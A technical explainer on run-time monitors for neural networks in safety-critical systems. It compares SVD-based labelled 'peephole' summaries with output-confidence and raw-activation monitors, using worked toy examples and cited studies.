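# Short labelled summaries of neural network activations for run-time monitoring of safety-critical systems

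## What run-time monitoring of a neural network is for

A run-time monitor checks a neural network on each input while the network is in service. It can warn an operator, write a log entry or trigger a fallback, such as a switch to a simpler controller. Engineers add monitors where a wrong output can do harm before anyone has looked at it, as in a self-driving car or a satellite out of radio contact. Many monitors reduce their observations to a single score. Another design produces a labelled summary, which is a short vector whose entries have readable names, called tags, such as "step fault" or "pedestrian". Whether the tags are useful depends on which failures the monitor has to catch and how well a single score already catches them.

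### A small classifier, and how it can be wrong with confidence

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector.

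Take a toy classifier that sorts shapes on a road into pedestrians and cars from two measurements, height h and width w in metres. Its one hidden layer has two units (the added constants are zero here):

a₁ = max(0, h − w)

a₂ = max(0, 2w − h)

The output layer computes a score for each class, 2a₁ for "pedestrian" and a₂ for "car". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier picks the class with the larger number, and that number is its output confidence.

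A person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide produces the activations (1.2, 0), the scores 2.4 and 0, and a confidence of 0.92 in "pedestrian". A car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide produces (0, 2.1) and a confidence of 0.89 in "car". A poplar 8.5 m tall and 2.5 m wide, which has the person's outline enlarged five times, produces the activations (6, 0) and the scores 12 and 0. The classifier labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence above 0.99999, higher than for the actual person. Softmax measures how far the winning class leads the other available classes, so a tree can get a high confidence as a pedestrian when the classifier has no "tree" class.

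The toy numbers illustrate a general problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU classifier by an ever larger factor drives the confidence in some class towards 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. Far enough along any straight line from the origin, the input stays in one region, and the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit. Rescaling the softmax does not help. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because any threshold that accepts the person also accepts the poplar.

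The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a remedy by adding an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. But this requires changing the network, which may not be an option for a team that has to monitor a finished one.

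### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why engineers usually cannot find all of a network's mistakes before the car leaves the factory. City traffic is an open environment, and nobody can list everything a car will meet there. Engineers also lack a specification to test against, because they have examples of pedestrians but no definition of one that a program could check. Mathematical verification can prove properties of small networks, but the approximate methods reviewed in the paper reached about 10,000 hidden units, when networks in practical use had millions. Ordinary testing scales better, but the usual measures of how thoroughly a test exercises a network correlate only weakly with the defects it finds.

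A monitor can carry out part of the verification of a neural controller while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that does this over a short look-ahead.

A system with a good average safety record can still fail repeatedly in one specific way, which is a reason to check inputs one at a time. Waymo's robotaxis are an example. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 of them because the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles (2026) in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having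 Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that the last three came after a software update meant to reduce this problem. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. The press accounts do not identify which part of the software failed, so the case supports run-time checking in general but is not evidence that a monitor reading activations would have caught these errors.

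### The failures a monitor should catch

Ordinary errors happen on inputs of a familiar kind. For example, the toy classifier labels a person 1.7 m tall with arms stretched to 1.6 m as a "car", with a confidence of 0.79. The label is wrong, but the confidence has dropped, which gives even a monitor that checks only the output some evidence of an error.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in operation and those it was trained on. The shift can be gradual, as when fog or an ageing sensor degrades familiar scenes, or total, as with the poplar.

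An attacker can deliberately alter an input by computing a small change, often invisible to a person, that pushes the input across a decision boundary. Some attacks also raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Manovi (2026), in the University of Bologna doctoral thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, tested an image classifier under two attacks of this type and found that output confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating attacked images from clean ones.

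Hardware faults corrupt the computation rather than the input. A high-energy particle can flip a stored bit, and the damage depends on which bit. In BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight bits for the exponent, a flip in exponent bit k changes the number by a factor of 2 to the power 2ᵏ (*V-ABFT*, 2026). A flip in the trailing digits usually changes it only slightly. If the toy classifier stored the person's activation of 1.2 in this format, flipping the fifth exponent bit (k = 4) would divide it by 65,536 and cut the confidence from 0.92 to 0.5. *AFarePart* (2025) separates flips in activations, which come from voltage dips or electromagnetic interference, from flips in the stored weights, which come from memory corruption or tampering. Memory with error-correcting codes handles some of these faults. The code in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) repairs single flipped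 bits and detects double ones. A monitor is meant to catch the faults that error correction misses.

### Four sources of a warning

Monitoring the network's output takes the least extra computation, because the network produces it anyway. One weakness, as Manovi points out, is that two inputs with identical confidence can have entirely different activations.

A monitor can instead read the raw activations and score, for example, their distance from the activations of the training data. This gives it access to everything the layer computed, but ties it to one version of the network. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines this problem in language models. Anything else computed from activations, labelled or not, also depends on the network version.

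A third option is to condense the activations into a short unlabelled vector first. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) extracts 112 features at each point where it reads the network and feeds them to a small second network, at a cost of 15 milliseconds per image. Since the features need no names, the designer is free to keep whatever numbers predict failure best. (The term raw-activation monitor, as used from here on, includes monitors of this kind.)

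A labelled summary is also short, but each entry has to mean something to a reader. The main example is the peephole, developed at the University of Bologna. It is computed using a layer's weights, clustering and tag frequencies. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) used it on data from the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. One version had a tag for each of five fault shapes (noise, offset, impulse, spectral change and step), and another had a tag for each wheel.

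For the toy classifier, the four sources might look like this:

| Source | Person | Poplar |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.92 | above 0.99999 |
| Raw activations | (1.2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Short unlabelled vector (here the sum of the activations) | 1.2 | 6 |
| Labelled summary (here each tag's share of that sum) | pedestrian 100%, car 0% | pedestrian 100%, car 0% |

### The case for names, and the case against

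The first advantage of labelled summaries is their small size. A convolutional layer in VGG16, a standard image classifier, can output 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 activations, or about 100 kilobytes at four bytes each. A summary with 100 tags takes 400 bytes, so a device can keep one for every input or transmit it over a slow link. However, a monitor that reads raw activations doesn't have to store them either. It can log a single score, which is smaller than a summary but contains less information about the activations.

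The computation is also bounded, because a peephole needs a fixed number of multiplications per input and no repeated runs of the network. Manovi measured an added 2.6 milliseconds per image on VGG16 for peepholes from many layers, compared with 23 milliseconds for a well-known distance-based monitor that reads raw activations. Checks on the output alone add almost no computation. These timings come from a data-centre processor, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values.

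A log of named entries also helps engineers investigate an incident afterwards, because they can see when "step fault" began to rise and get some idea of what went wrong. An entry such as "step fault, wheel 2" suggests what a satellite operator might check first, while an anomaly score of 0.93 indicates only that something is wrong.

However, compression loses information, possibly including what the monitor needs. In the table, the activations for the person and the poplar are clearly different, but their shares are identical. A peephole's entries also sum to one, so how unusual an input is can show up only indirectly, as an odd mixture of tags or a disagreement between layers. The compression step keeps the directions that carry most of a layer's energy, but Manovi acknowledges that in anomaly detection the informative variation may lie in the directions it drops. A tag for "unusually large"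 would have caught the poplar, but someone has to think of the tag in advance, and distribution shift consists largely of things nobody anticipated.

A readable label can also be wrong, which may do more harm than having no label. When Capelli and colleagues injected faults into one wheel at a time, the peepholes located impulses and noise well on all four wheels, but for the other three fault types they showed a strong tendency to indicate the first wheel. An engineer who trusted that label could end up inspecting a healthy wheel. The paper treats the result as a useful discovery about a bias in the underlying network. That may be right, but the summarising step could also cause the confusion, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

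### Measuring a monitor

Evaluations of all these monitors often report two metrics, AUC and FPR@95. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case (say, a fault) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases that set off the alarm) when the threshold is set to catch 95% of positive cases.

Suppose a monitor scores 20 faulty inputs and 10 normal ones, which makes 200 possible pairs. Sixteen faults score above every normal input, so the fault ranks higher in 160 pairs. Three more faults each score above only four normal inputs, which adds 12 pairs, and the last fault scores below everything. The AUC is 172/200 = 0.86, which seems good. But to catch 95% of the faults, the threshold must be low enough to include 19 of the 20, and at that level six of the ten normal inputs also trigger an alarm,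 so FPR@95 is 0.6.

Real results show the same gap. When Manovi used output confidence to separate correct from incorrect answers on an image classifier, the AUC was 0.90 and the FPR@95 was 0.57. (Authors differ on which class they call positive, so it pays to check before comparing figures.)

Neither number reflects how rare faults are. Capelli and colleagues set their alarm threshold so that fewer than one normal window of telemetry in 1,000 would trigger it. If a monitor with a false-positive rate of exactly 0.001 caught 95% of faults and ran on a million windows, 20 of which contained a fault, it would catch 19 faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 53 for every true one. To get down to one false alarm per true one, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00002. False alarms often come in bursts on neighbouring windows, so an operator may face fewer separate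 episodes than these figures suggest, and requiring several alarms in a row can reduce them further. A designer can also raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more faults. Lowering it produces more false alarms, and Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a monitor that warns about every input makes the system safe but useless.

In the example, about 98% of the summaries that reach an operator would describe windows with nothing wrong in them. If every tag names a fault, as in the satellite study, each of those summaries will still name a fault.

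## How activations are turned into a short labelled summary

A peephole is calculated from one layer of a finished network, without changing the network. The calculation reduces the numbers entering the layer to a short unlabelled vector, the corevector, and compares it with clusters of earlier corevectors. It then scores each tag on the list by how often the tag occurred in the clusters that the corevector resembles. These scores always add up to one, so a peephole indicates a fault even when nothing is wrong. The formulas below follow the satellite study by Capelli and colleagues, and the small numerical examples are for illustration.

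### Projecting activations onto a layer's main directions

Write x for the vector of n activations entering a layer, W for the layer's table of weights (m rows and n columns) and b for its m added constants, or biases. Before any non-linear function, the layer computes y = Wx + b. Appending the number 1 to x lets a single matrix do both jobs:

y = A[x; 1], where A = [W | b]

The matrix A is W with b attached as one more column.

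The singular value decomposition splits A into three factors:

A = PΣQᵀ

The raised T means that the rows and columns of Q are swapped. The matrices apply from right to left. Qᵀ rotates the input onto a new set of perpendicular axes, Σ stretches or shrinks it along each axis, and P rotates the result into the output space. The stretching factors are the singular values, ordered by convention from largest to smallest. The columns of Q, called the right singular vectors, are the corresponding input directions, and the layer responds most strongly to the first.

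The designer keeps the first κ columns of Q, written Q′, and computes the corevector:

v = Q′ᵀ[x; 1]

Each of its κ entries measures how far the input extends along one of the kept directions. The singular values are used only to choose which directions to keep.

The toy road classifier's hidden layer computes h − w and 2w − h from an object's height h and width w, so the rows of W are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and b is zero. The singular values of W are 2.618 and 0.382. The matching directions are (0.526, −0.851), which roughly measures how slender an object is, and (0.851, 0.526), which roughly measures its size. With κ = 1, the corevector is the single number 0.526h − 0.851w. This separates the person, at 0.47, from the car, at −0.74.

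The formula computes v from the layer's input rather than its output, using a Q′ that the designer computed beforehand from uncorrupted weights. If a particle flips a bit in the layer's own weights, y therefore changes but v does not. The damage can appear only in the corevectors of later layers, so damage to the last layer's weights appears in none. A flipped bit in the stored copy of Q′ corrupts the summary while the network works normally.

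Convolutional layers need an extra step because their weights are small filters that slide across an image, not an ordinary matrix. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, describe two ways to unfold the filters into a matrix. The compact matrix has one row per filter and is applied to every patch of the image. For 512 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels in 512 channels, it has 512 rows and 4,608 columns. The larger matrix has one row for each filter at each position. For a 14 × 14 output, it has about 100,000 rows and 131,000 columns, mostly filled with zeros. Both matrices produce the same output, but the singular vectors of the compact one describe patterns within a patch, while those of the larger one describe patterns across the whole image. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the compact form because it reflects that a filter acts the same way everywhere.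 However, it produces one short vector per patch, and the designer still has to combine these vectors.

### Comparing a corevector with earlier ones

The designer first rescales each entry of v to have mean zero and variance one over the training data. A Gaussian mixture then describes the rescaled corevectors as C overlapping clouds, or clusters. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ, a weight φⱼ (roughly its share of the data) and a covariance matrix Kⱼ, which records how wide the cloud is in each direction and how it tilts. The likelihood of a corevector under cluster j, including the cluster's weight, is

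γⱼ(v) = φⱼ · exp(−½ (v − μⱼ)ᵀ Kⱼ⁻¹ (v − μⱼ)) / √((2π)^κ det Kⱼ)

The product inside the exponential is the squared distance from the cluster's centre, measured in units of the cluster's width in that direction. The determinant det Kⱼ grows with the cluster's volume, so dividing by its square root gives a broad cluster a lower peak.

Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all of them gives the memberships:

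dⱼ = γⱼ(v) / (γ₁(v) + … + γ_C(v))

Manovi also considers two simpler ways to form the clusters, k-means and Ward's method. K-means uses plain distance and therefore suits round clusters. Ward's method merges small groups step by step while keeping the spread within each group low. A Gaussian mixture can also fit long or tilted clusters, but it has many more numbers to estimate. With 50 directions and 50 clusters, as in the satellite study, full covariance matrices bring the total to about 66,000.

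### Attaching the tags

The clustering uses no labels, so at this point the clusters have no names. To attach tags, the designer passes labelled examples through the same steps, assigns each one to a cluster, and counts. The tag matrix U has a row for each tag and a column for each cluster. Its entry Uᵢⱼ is the share of examples in cluster j that carry tag i. The peephole is then

p = Ud

This is an average of the columns of U, weighted by the memberships.

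Take three clusters, three of the satellite tags and 190 labelled examples. Each cell below gives a count, followed by the resulting entry of U:

| Tag | Cluster 1 (100 examples) | Cluster 2 (50 examples) | Cluster 3 (40 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 90, or 0.9 | 10, or 0.2 | 0, or 0 |
| Step | 10, or 0.1 | 35, or 0.7 | 12, or 0.3 |
| Offset | 0, or 0 | 5, or 0.1 | 28, or 0.7 |

Suppose a new input has likelihoods of 0.0035, 0.0010 and 0.0005 under the three clusters. They add up to 0.005, so the memberships are d = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The entries of the peephole are:

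- Impulse: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.67
- Step: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24
- Offset: 0 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.09

So p = (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and the leading tag is "impulse".

Reading this as a 67% chance of an impulse fault requires some assumptions, including that an input's position within its cluster makes no difference to its tag, and that faults occur in service in the same proportions as in the labelled examples. In the satellite study, Capelli and colleagues used equal numbers of each fault type, which is convenient for testing but unlikely in orbit. If impulses were ten times rarer in service than in the table, and the other faults were as common as in the table, cluster 1 would contain nine impulses for every ten steps, and its leading tag would change. A high entry also shows only that similar inputs carried the tag, not that the network used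 that property to reach its output.

No entry of p can exceed the largest number in its row of the tag matrix U, so with this table "offset" cannot go above 0.7, even for a perfect example of an offset. An operator who compares tags by size should know these limits.

### Offline preparation and run-time work

Most of the work happens once, before the system goes into service:

| Offline, once | At run time, for each input |
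|---|---|
| Decompose A and store Q′ | Compute v = Q′ᵀ[x; 1] |
| Collect corevectors from the training data and store their means and variances | Rescale v |
| Fit the mixture and store φⱼ, μⱼ and Kⱼ for each cluster | Compute the likelihoods γⱼ and memberships dⱼ |
| Count tags in each cluster and store U | Compute p = Ud |

The designer must also choose κ and the number of clusters offline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) used an image classifier's classes as tags and tuned both settings so that the true class would appear among the three largest entries as often as possible. For an earlier version of the method, Manovi chose κ with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match the true classes after correcting for chance agreement. Both criteria favour settings that separate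 known classes, without testing whether those settings preserve signs of an unfamiliar input.

The projection usually takes the most computation at run time. For a layer with 25,088 inputs and κ = 50, it takes about 1.25 million multiplications, while the remaining steps take about 130,000 with 50 clusters and a few tags. Stored at four bytes per number, Q′ occupies about 5 megabytes, which is far more than the summary itself.

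In their 2025 paper, Capelli and colleagues found that the projection accounted for roughly 90% of the added time on VGG16 and 60% on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. They call the method lightweight, which is fair compared with some of its competitors, but it added substantial time relative to the network itself. Reading 13 layers of VGG16 added 2.8 times the network's own running time, and reading 25 layers of ViT-B/16 added 0.95 times. A designer with a tight time limit would have to read fewer layers.

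### How the method reached this form

In 2022, before the peephole was introduced, Praggastis and colleagues described activations through the singular vectors of the weights to look for the features that matter most to an image classifier.

The Bologna group then combined the projection with clustering in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (Manovi, Capelli and colleagues, 2024). They tested the combination on a VGG-family network with two standard small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FMNIST. At the time, "peephole" meant the unlabelled projection, which the group now calls the corevector.

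The early form that Manovi describes used one cluster for each class and no tag matrix in its run-time calculation. A "softmin" function turned the distances from a corevector to the cluster centres into memberships by raising e to the power of minus each distance and dividing each result by their sum. A monitor could then check whether the closest cluster was the one for the network's predicted class. A stricter check required the membership for the predicted class to exceed a threshold.

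Allowing only one cluster per class is restrictive, because a class can occupy several separate regions (cars seen from the front and from the side, for instance) and two classes can share a region. By December 2025, Capelli and colleagues had dropped this restriction. They let the number of clusters vary, fitted Gaussian mixtures, and used tag frequencies to translate clusters into classes, a step they credit to Liu and Arik (2020). They also placed the results from many layers side by side in an evidence map and derived a consistency score from it.

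The tags in that version were still the classifier's own classes, so each layer's summary was in effect another classification of the same input. The 2026 satellite paper uses an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and has no classes. Its tags name fault shapes or reaction wheels, which the network was not trained to recognise.

The terminology has not fully settled. Manovi's 2026 thesis adopts the new names, but one passage still uses "peephole" for the vector of memberships, and the thesis swaps the rows and columns of the tag matrix. Readers may therefore need to check whether a given "peephole" includes tags.

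### What the truncation discards

Keeping only κ directions is justified because the truncated decomposition is the closest to A among all matrices of rank κ (those that respond to at most κ independent input directions). Its squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Capelli and colleagues also show in their 2025 paper that the truncation gives the best approximation to the layer's output when averaged over random inputs with mean zero and variance one.

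That average also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated, but real activations are never negative after a ReLU, and many of them rise and fall together. So the guarantee applies to the weights and to an idealised input. It does not ensure that the kept directions contain the differences that matter for safety.

The toy classifier shows how truncation can fail even when the kept direction accounts for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, as it does with κ = 1. A building 17.07 m tall and 10 m wide has a corevector of 0.47, the same as the person's, and the classifier labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence above 0.9999. A monitor could easily tell the two apart from their raw activations, which are (7.07, 2.93) for the building and (1.2, 0) for the person. It cannot do so from the corevector, however good its clusters and tags are, because the two differ in size, which is the direction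 that the truncation dropped. For the building, the kept direction accounts for less than 3% of the squared length of the layer's response.

There is experimental evidence that the dropped directions can matter in real networks too. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, decomposed the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. This layer turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any score. They split each activation vector into a part along the leading directions and a part along the rest, choosing the split so that the two parts had about the same average length. They then scored each image by how closely its vector, or one part of it, pointed in the same direction as those of the most similar training images. The AUC for telling unfamiliar images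 from familiar ones was:

| Part of the activation vector | Very unfamiliar images | Images closer to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Leading directions | 0.763 | 0.702 |
| Whole vector | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| Remaining directions | 0.927 | 0.675 |

The part that truncation discards worked best by a wide margin for very unfamiliar images. Zöngür and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushes activations towards directions that separate the known classes, even when an image belongs to none of them. Training has little influence on directions that barely affect the class scores, so differences between inputs remain there.

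For images closer to the training data, however, the leading directions did slightly better than the rest. On MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the remaining directions gave an average AUC of only 0.762 over four datasets, while a different score based on the leading directions reached 0.950. The experiments covered only a classifier's last layer and used no Gaussian mixtures or tags. They show that truncation can remove the best evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but they do not measure how much of that evidence a peephole loses in a given system.

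Training may remove some of the evidence before the truncation does. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that when all the training data come from a single domain, supervised training compresses the features into a few class-related directions and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. A monitor that reads the raw activations of such a network would face the same problem.

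### Less information, but sometimes easier to use

Information theory sets a limit on any summary of this kind. The mutual information I(F; x) measures how much knowing the activations x reduces the uncertainty about F, the fault that is present. The data-processing inequality states that if a monitor computes p from x alone, then

I(F; p) ≤ I(F; x)

The steps from x to v, v to d and d to p can each lose information about the fault, but none can add any. The last step usually loses some. The memberships can be calculated from p in the worked example, which has as many clusters as tags, but not with 50 clusters and five tags, because many different sets of memberships then give the same p. For example, an even split between two tags could come from an input halfway between two clear-cut clusters or an input in the middle of a mixed cluster.

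The inequality compares p only with the activations from which the monitor computed it, so peepholes from 13 layers could still outperform a monitor that reads raw activations from a single layer.

It also describes the best possible detector, whereas designers have to train theirs on a limited number of examples. Suppose a team has 200 labelled faults and wants to train a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With 25,088 activations as inputs, the classifier can almost always fit all 200 labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. With five inputs, it generally cannot fit shuffled labels, so a good fit is much stronger evidence of learning. A short vector can therefore lead to a better detector when examples are scarce, even though it contains less information.

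This is an argument for short vectors, not for names, and an unlabelled corevector benefits from it too.

### Why a tag needs a separate novelty score

Dividing by the sum of the likelihoods discards information about how far an input lies from all the clusters. Suppose there are two clusters, and an input has likelihoods of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴². Its first membership is 10⁻⁴⁰ / (10⁻⁴⁰ + 10⁻⁴²), or about 0.99, and its second is about 0.01. An input with likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.001 has the same memberships. If these were clusters 1 and 2 in the table of tags, both inputs would get "impulse" with a share of 0.89.

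An input further from the training data can even get a more confident tag. For example, if two equally common clusters lie along a single line, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, an input at 1 has a membership of 0.88 in the right-hand cluster. An input at 10 has a membership above 0.99999999, although no training example was near it. The poplar's high softmax confidence had the same cause. The older softmin version has the same flaw, since distances of 1 and 6 give the same memberships as distances of 101 and 106.

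When clusters have different widths, an input may be assigned mostly to a cluster whose centre is not the nearest. Suppose one cluster is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another at 10 with a standard deviation of 3. An input at −15 is closer to the first centre, but almost all of its membership goes to the second cluster, because the density of a wider cluster falls more slowly with distance. Very unusual inputs can therefore collect in one wide cluster and all receive its tags. This may be one way the summarising step comes to favour a single tag, as the satellite peepholes favoured the first wheel.

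The fixed list of tags creates a different problem, which can also affect inputs close to the training data. The five fault shapes in the satellite study do not include a slow drift. If a sensor began to drift, the peephole would still have to divide its total among those five. The largest share might go to "offset", a fairly useful hint, or to a misleading tag. Adding an "other" tag would help only with unlisted faults for which someone had collected examples.

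Praggastis and colleagues object more generally to starting from a list of human concepts. Doing so assumes that people know in advance everything that matters, and it can hide features that the network uses legitimately but nobody expected. They prefer to find out first which features are important to the network and then look for names. The peephole method partly meets this objection because its clusters form without labels. An engineer could examine a cluster that matches no tag well and perhaps discover a new kind of fault. However, the system would have to log the cluster memberships as well as p, because p does not identify the cluster.

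The monitor can at least use a separate novelty score to warn the operator that an input is unfamiliar and that its tag deserves little trust. One such score takes almost no extra computation, because it is the sum of the likelihoods, which the monitor already computes as a divisor. This sum is the density of the mixture at v, and a low density means that few training examples had similar corevectors.

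The threshold has to come from normal data, because the raw values are hard to judge by eye. In one dimension, a likelihood of 10⁻⁴⁰ under a standard Gaussian would put an input more than 13 standard deviations from the centre. In a single cluster with 50 independent, standardised entries, roughly one of the cluster's own members in 4,000 would score that low. (Numbers this small are also awkward for 32-bit arithmetic, so it is safer to work with their logarithms.)

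Even this score cannot detect a difference in the directions that the truncation dropped. The building and the person have the same corevector, so they also have the same density. To detect the building, a monitor could measure the length of the discarded part. The columns of Q′ are perpendicular and have length one, so subtracting the squared length of v (before rescaling) from the squared length of [x; 1] gives the squared length of the discarded part. The discarded part has a length of about 2 for the person and 20 for the building. Zöngür and colleagues describe an earlier detector that similarly scores the length of the activation vector's component along directions that don't affect the network's output.

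The satellite system instead detects anomalies using only an unlabelled novelty score. Its autoencoder reconstructs each window of telemetry, and the size of the reconstruction error is the score. The system computes a peephole only when the error crosses the alarm threshold, so the tags describe the anomaly but play no part in detecting it.

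## How monitors that read raw activations work

A raw-activation monitor checks the layers between a network's input and output, whereas the satellite system detects anomalies by comparing the output with the input. After training, the designer runs the training data through the network again and stores a description of the activations in one or more layers. In service, the monitor warns when a new input's activations do not fit that description. Which anomalies it misses depends largely on what the description leaves out.

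### On/off patterns

A very coarse description records only which units are on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor of this type for ReLU layers, where a unit counts as off if its activation is zero:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the on/off patterns of a layer near the output as strings of ones and zeros.
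3. Add every string within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one. (The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two strings differ.)
4. In service, look up the new input's pattern in the set for the predicted class, and warn if it is missing.

With three units and the stored pattern 001, setting γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The sets grow quickly, so Cheng and colleagues store them in binary decision diagrams, graphs that save space by merging the parts that patterns share. A lookup takes at most one step per unit. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so in a larger layer the monitor covers only the units with the most influence on the class score.

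The choice of γ matters a great deal. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and the monitor read a layer of 40 units. The last column below follows from the other figures:

| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

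At γ = 2 the monitor rarely warns and its warnings deserve some attention, but it misses five out of six errors. On German traffic signs, a stop-sign monitor that read 21 of a layer's 84 units warned on 33% of images at γ = 0 and 4.6% at γ = 3. Just over half of the images it warned on at γ = 3 were misclassified.

A warning proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within distance γ of the new one. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector, because real traffic will differ from any test set. But a warning does not prove that the network's answer is wrong. Even at γ = 2, about two thirds of the warnings on MNIST were for correct answers.

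The monitor misses any change in how strongly units respond that doesn't switch them on or off. In the toy road classifier, the person's activations are (1.2, 0) and the poplar's are (6, 0), so both have the pattern 10. A flipped bit that multiplies an active unit's output by 65,536 also leaves that layer's pattern unchanged.

### Boxes

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep the sizes of the activations. For each class, they use k-means to group the activation vectors of correctly classified training inputs, then record the lowest and highest value of every unit in each group. These ranges form a box, which is a rectangle if there are two units. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new vector lies inside at least one box for the predicted class. If it watches several layers, the vector from every layer must pass this test.

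In the paper's small example, one class has the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for this class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new vector at (0.45, 0.60) would trigger a warning because it falls outside the box, but one at (0.31, 0.51) would not, even though it lies in an empty corner of the box.

If the toy classifier's training pedestrians all have a₁ between 0.9 and 1.5 and a₂ equal to 0, a box flags the poplar. It also flags the 17-metre building, which the one-number corevector did not distinguish from a person. It misses a bollard 1.2 m tall and 0.1 m wide, because the bollard's activations, (1.1, 0), fall within those ranges. A person 1.6 m tall and 0.5 m wide has the same activations, so no monitor that reads only this layer could reject the bollard and accept the person.

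A box monitor never warns about an input that the designer used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from the known classes would enlarge them, a warning always means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. In practice nobody can confirm convergence from a finite dataset, so the researchers simulated it by enlarging the boxes to include the test images of the known classes. This removed the false warnings and often barely changed how many novel inputs the monitor caught. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to converge, so the researchers used coarser groups and enlarged each box by 10%.

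For their main test, they trained networks on some of the classes in four image datasets and treated the remaining classes as novel. Rejecting answers with an output confidence below 0.9 or 0.99 worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Checking 10,000 digits took 17 seconds with on/off patterns from one layer and 2 seconds with boxes from four layers, and the pattern method ran out of memory (8 gigabytes) on a layer of 84 units. The paper's comparison of preparation times, 8 seconds for boxes and 48 for patterns, is less convincing because the 8 seconds appear to leave out about 159 seconds of clustering.

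A single unit slightly out of range triggers a warning. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that tolerates a fixed number of violations, such as two. The paper also explains how boxes can help with formal verification when a network is too large to verify as a whole. Engineers prove a property of the later layers for every vector inside the box, and the proof covers every input the monitor accepts.

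Recent work combines boxes with on/off patterns. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded score. In its illustrative example, it groups the training data by the Hamming distance between patterns before drawing the boxes. It also shows that, within any one linear region of a ReLU network, a box corresponds to a list of linear inequalities on the input. The toy pedestrian box accepts objects that are 0.9 to 1.5 m taller than they are wide and at least twice as tall as wide. An engineer can check that rule by reading it, but this would be impractical for a deep network with thousands of pixels as input.

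### Allowing for small changes

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, used activation monitors on a laboratory race track. Small variations between images, such as changes in daylight, caused false warnings in ordinary conditions. Enlarging the stored description with validation data was not enough to fix this.

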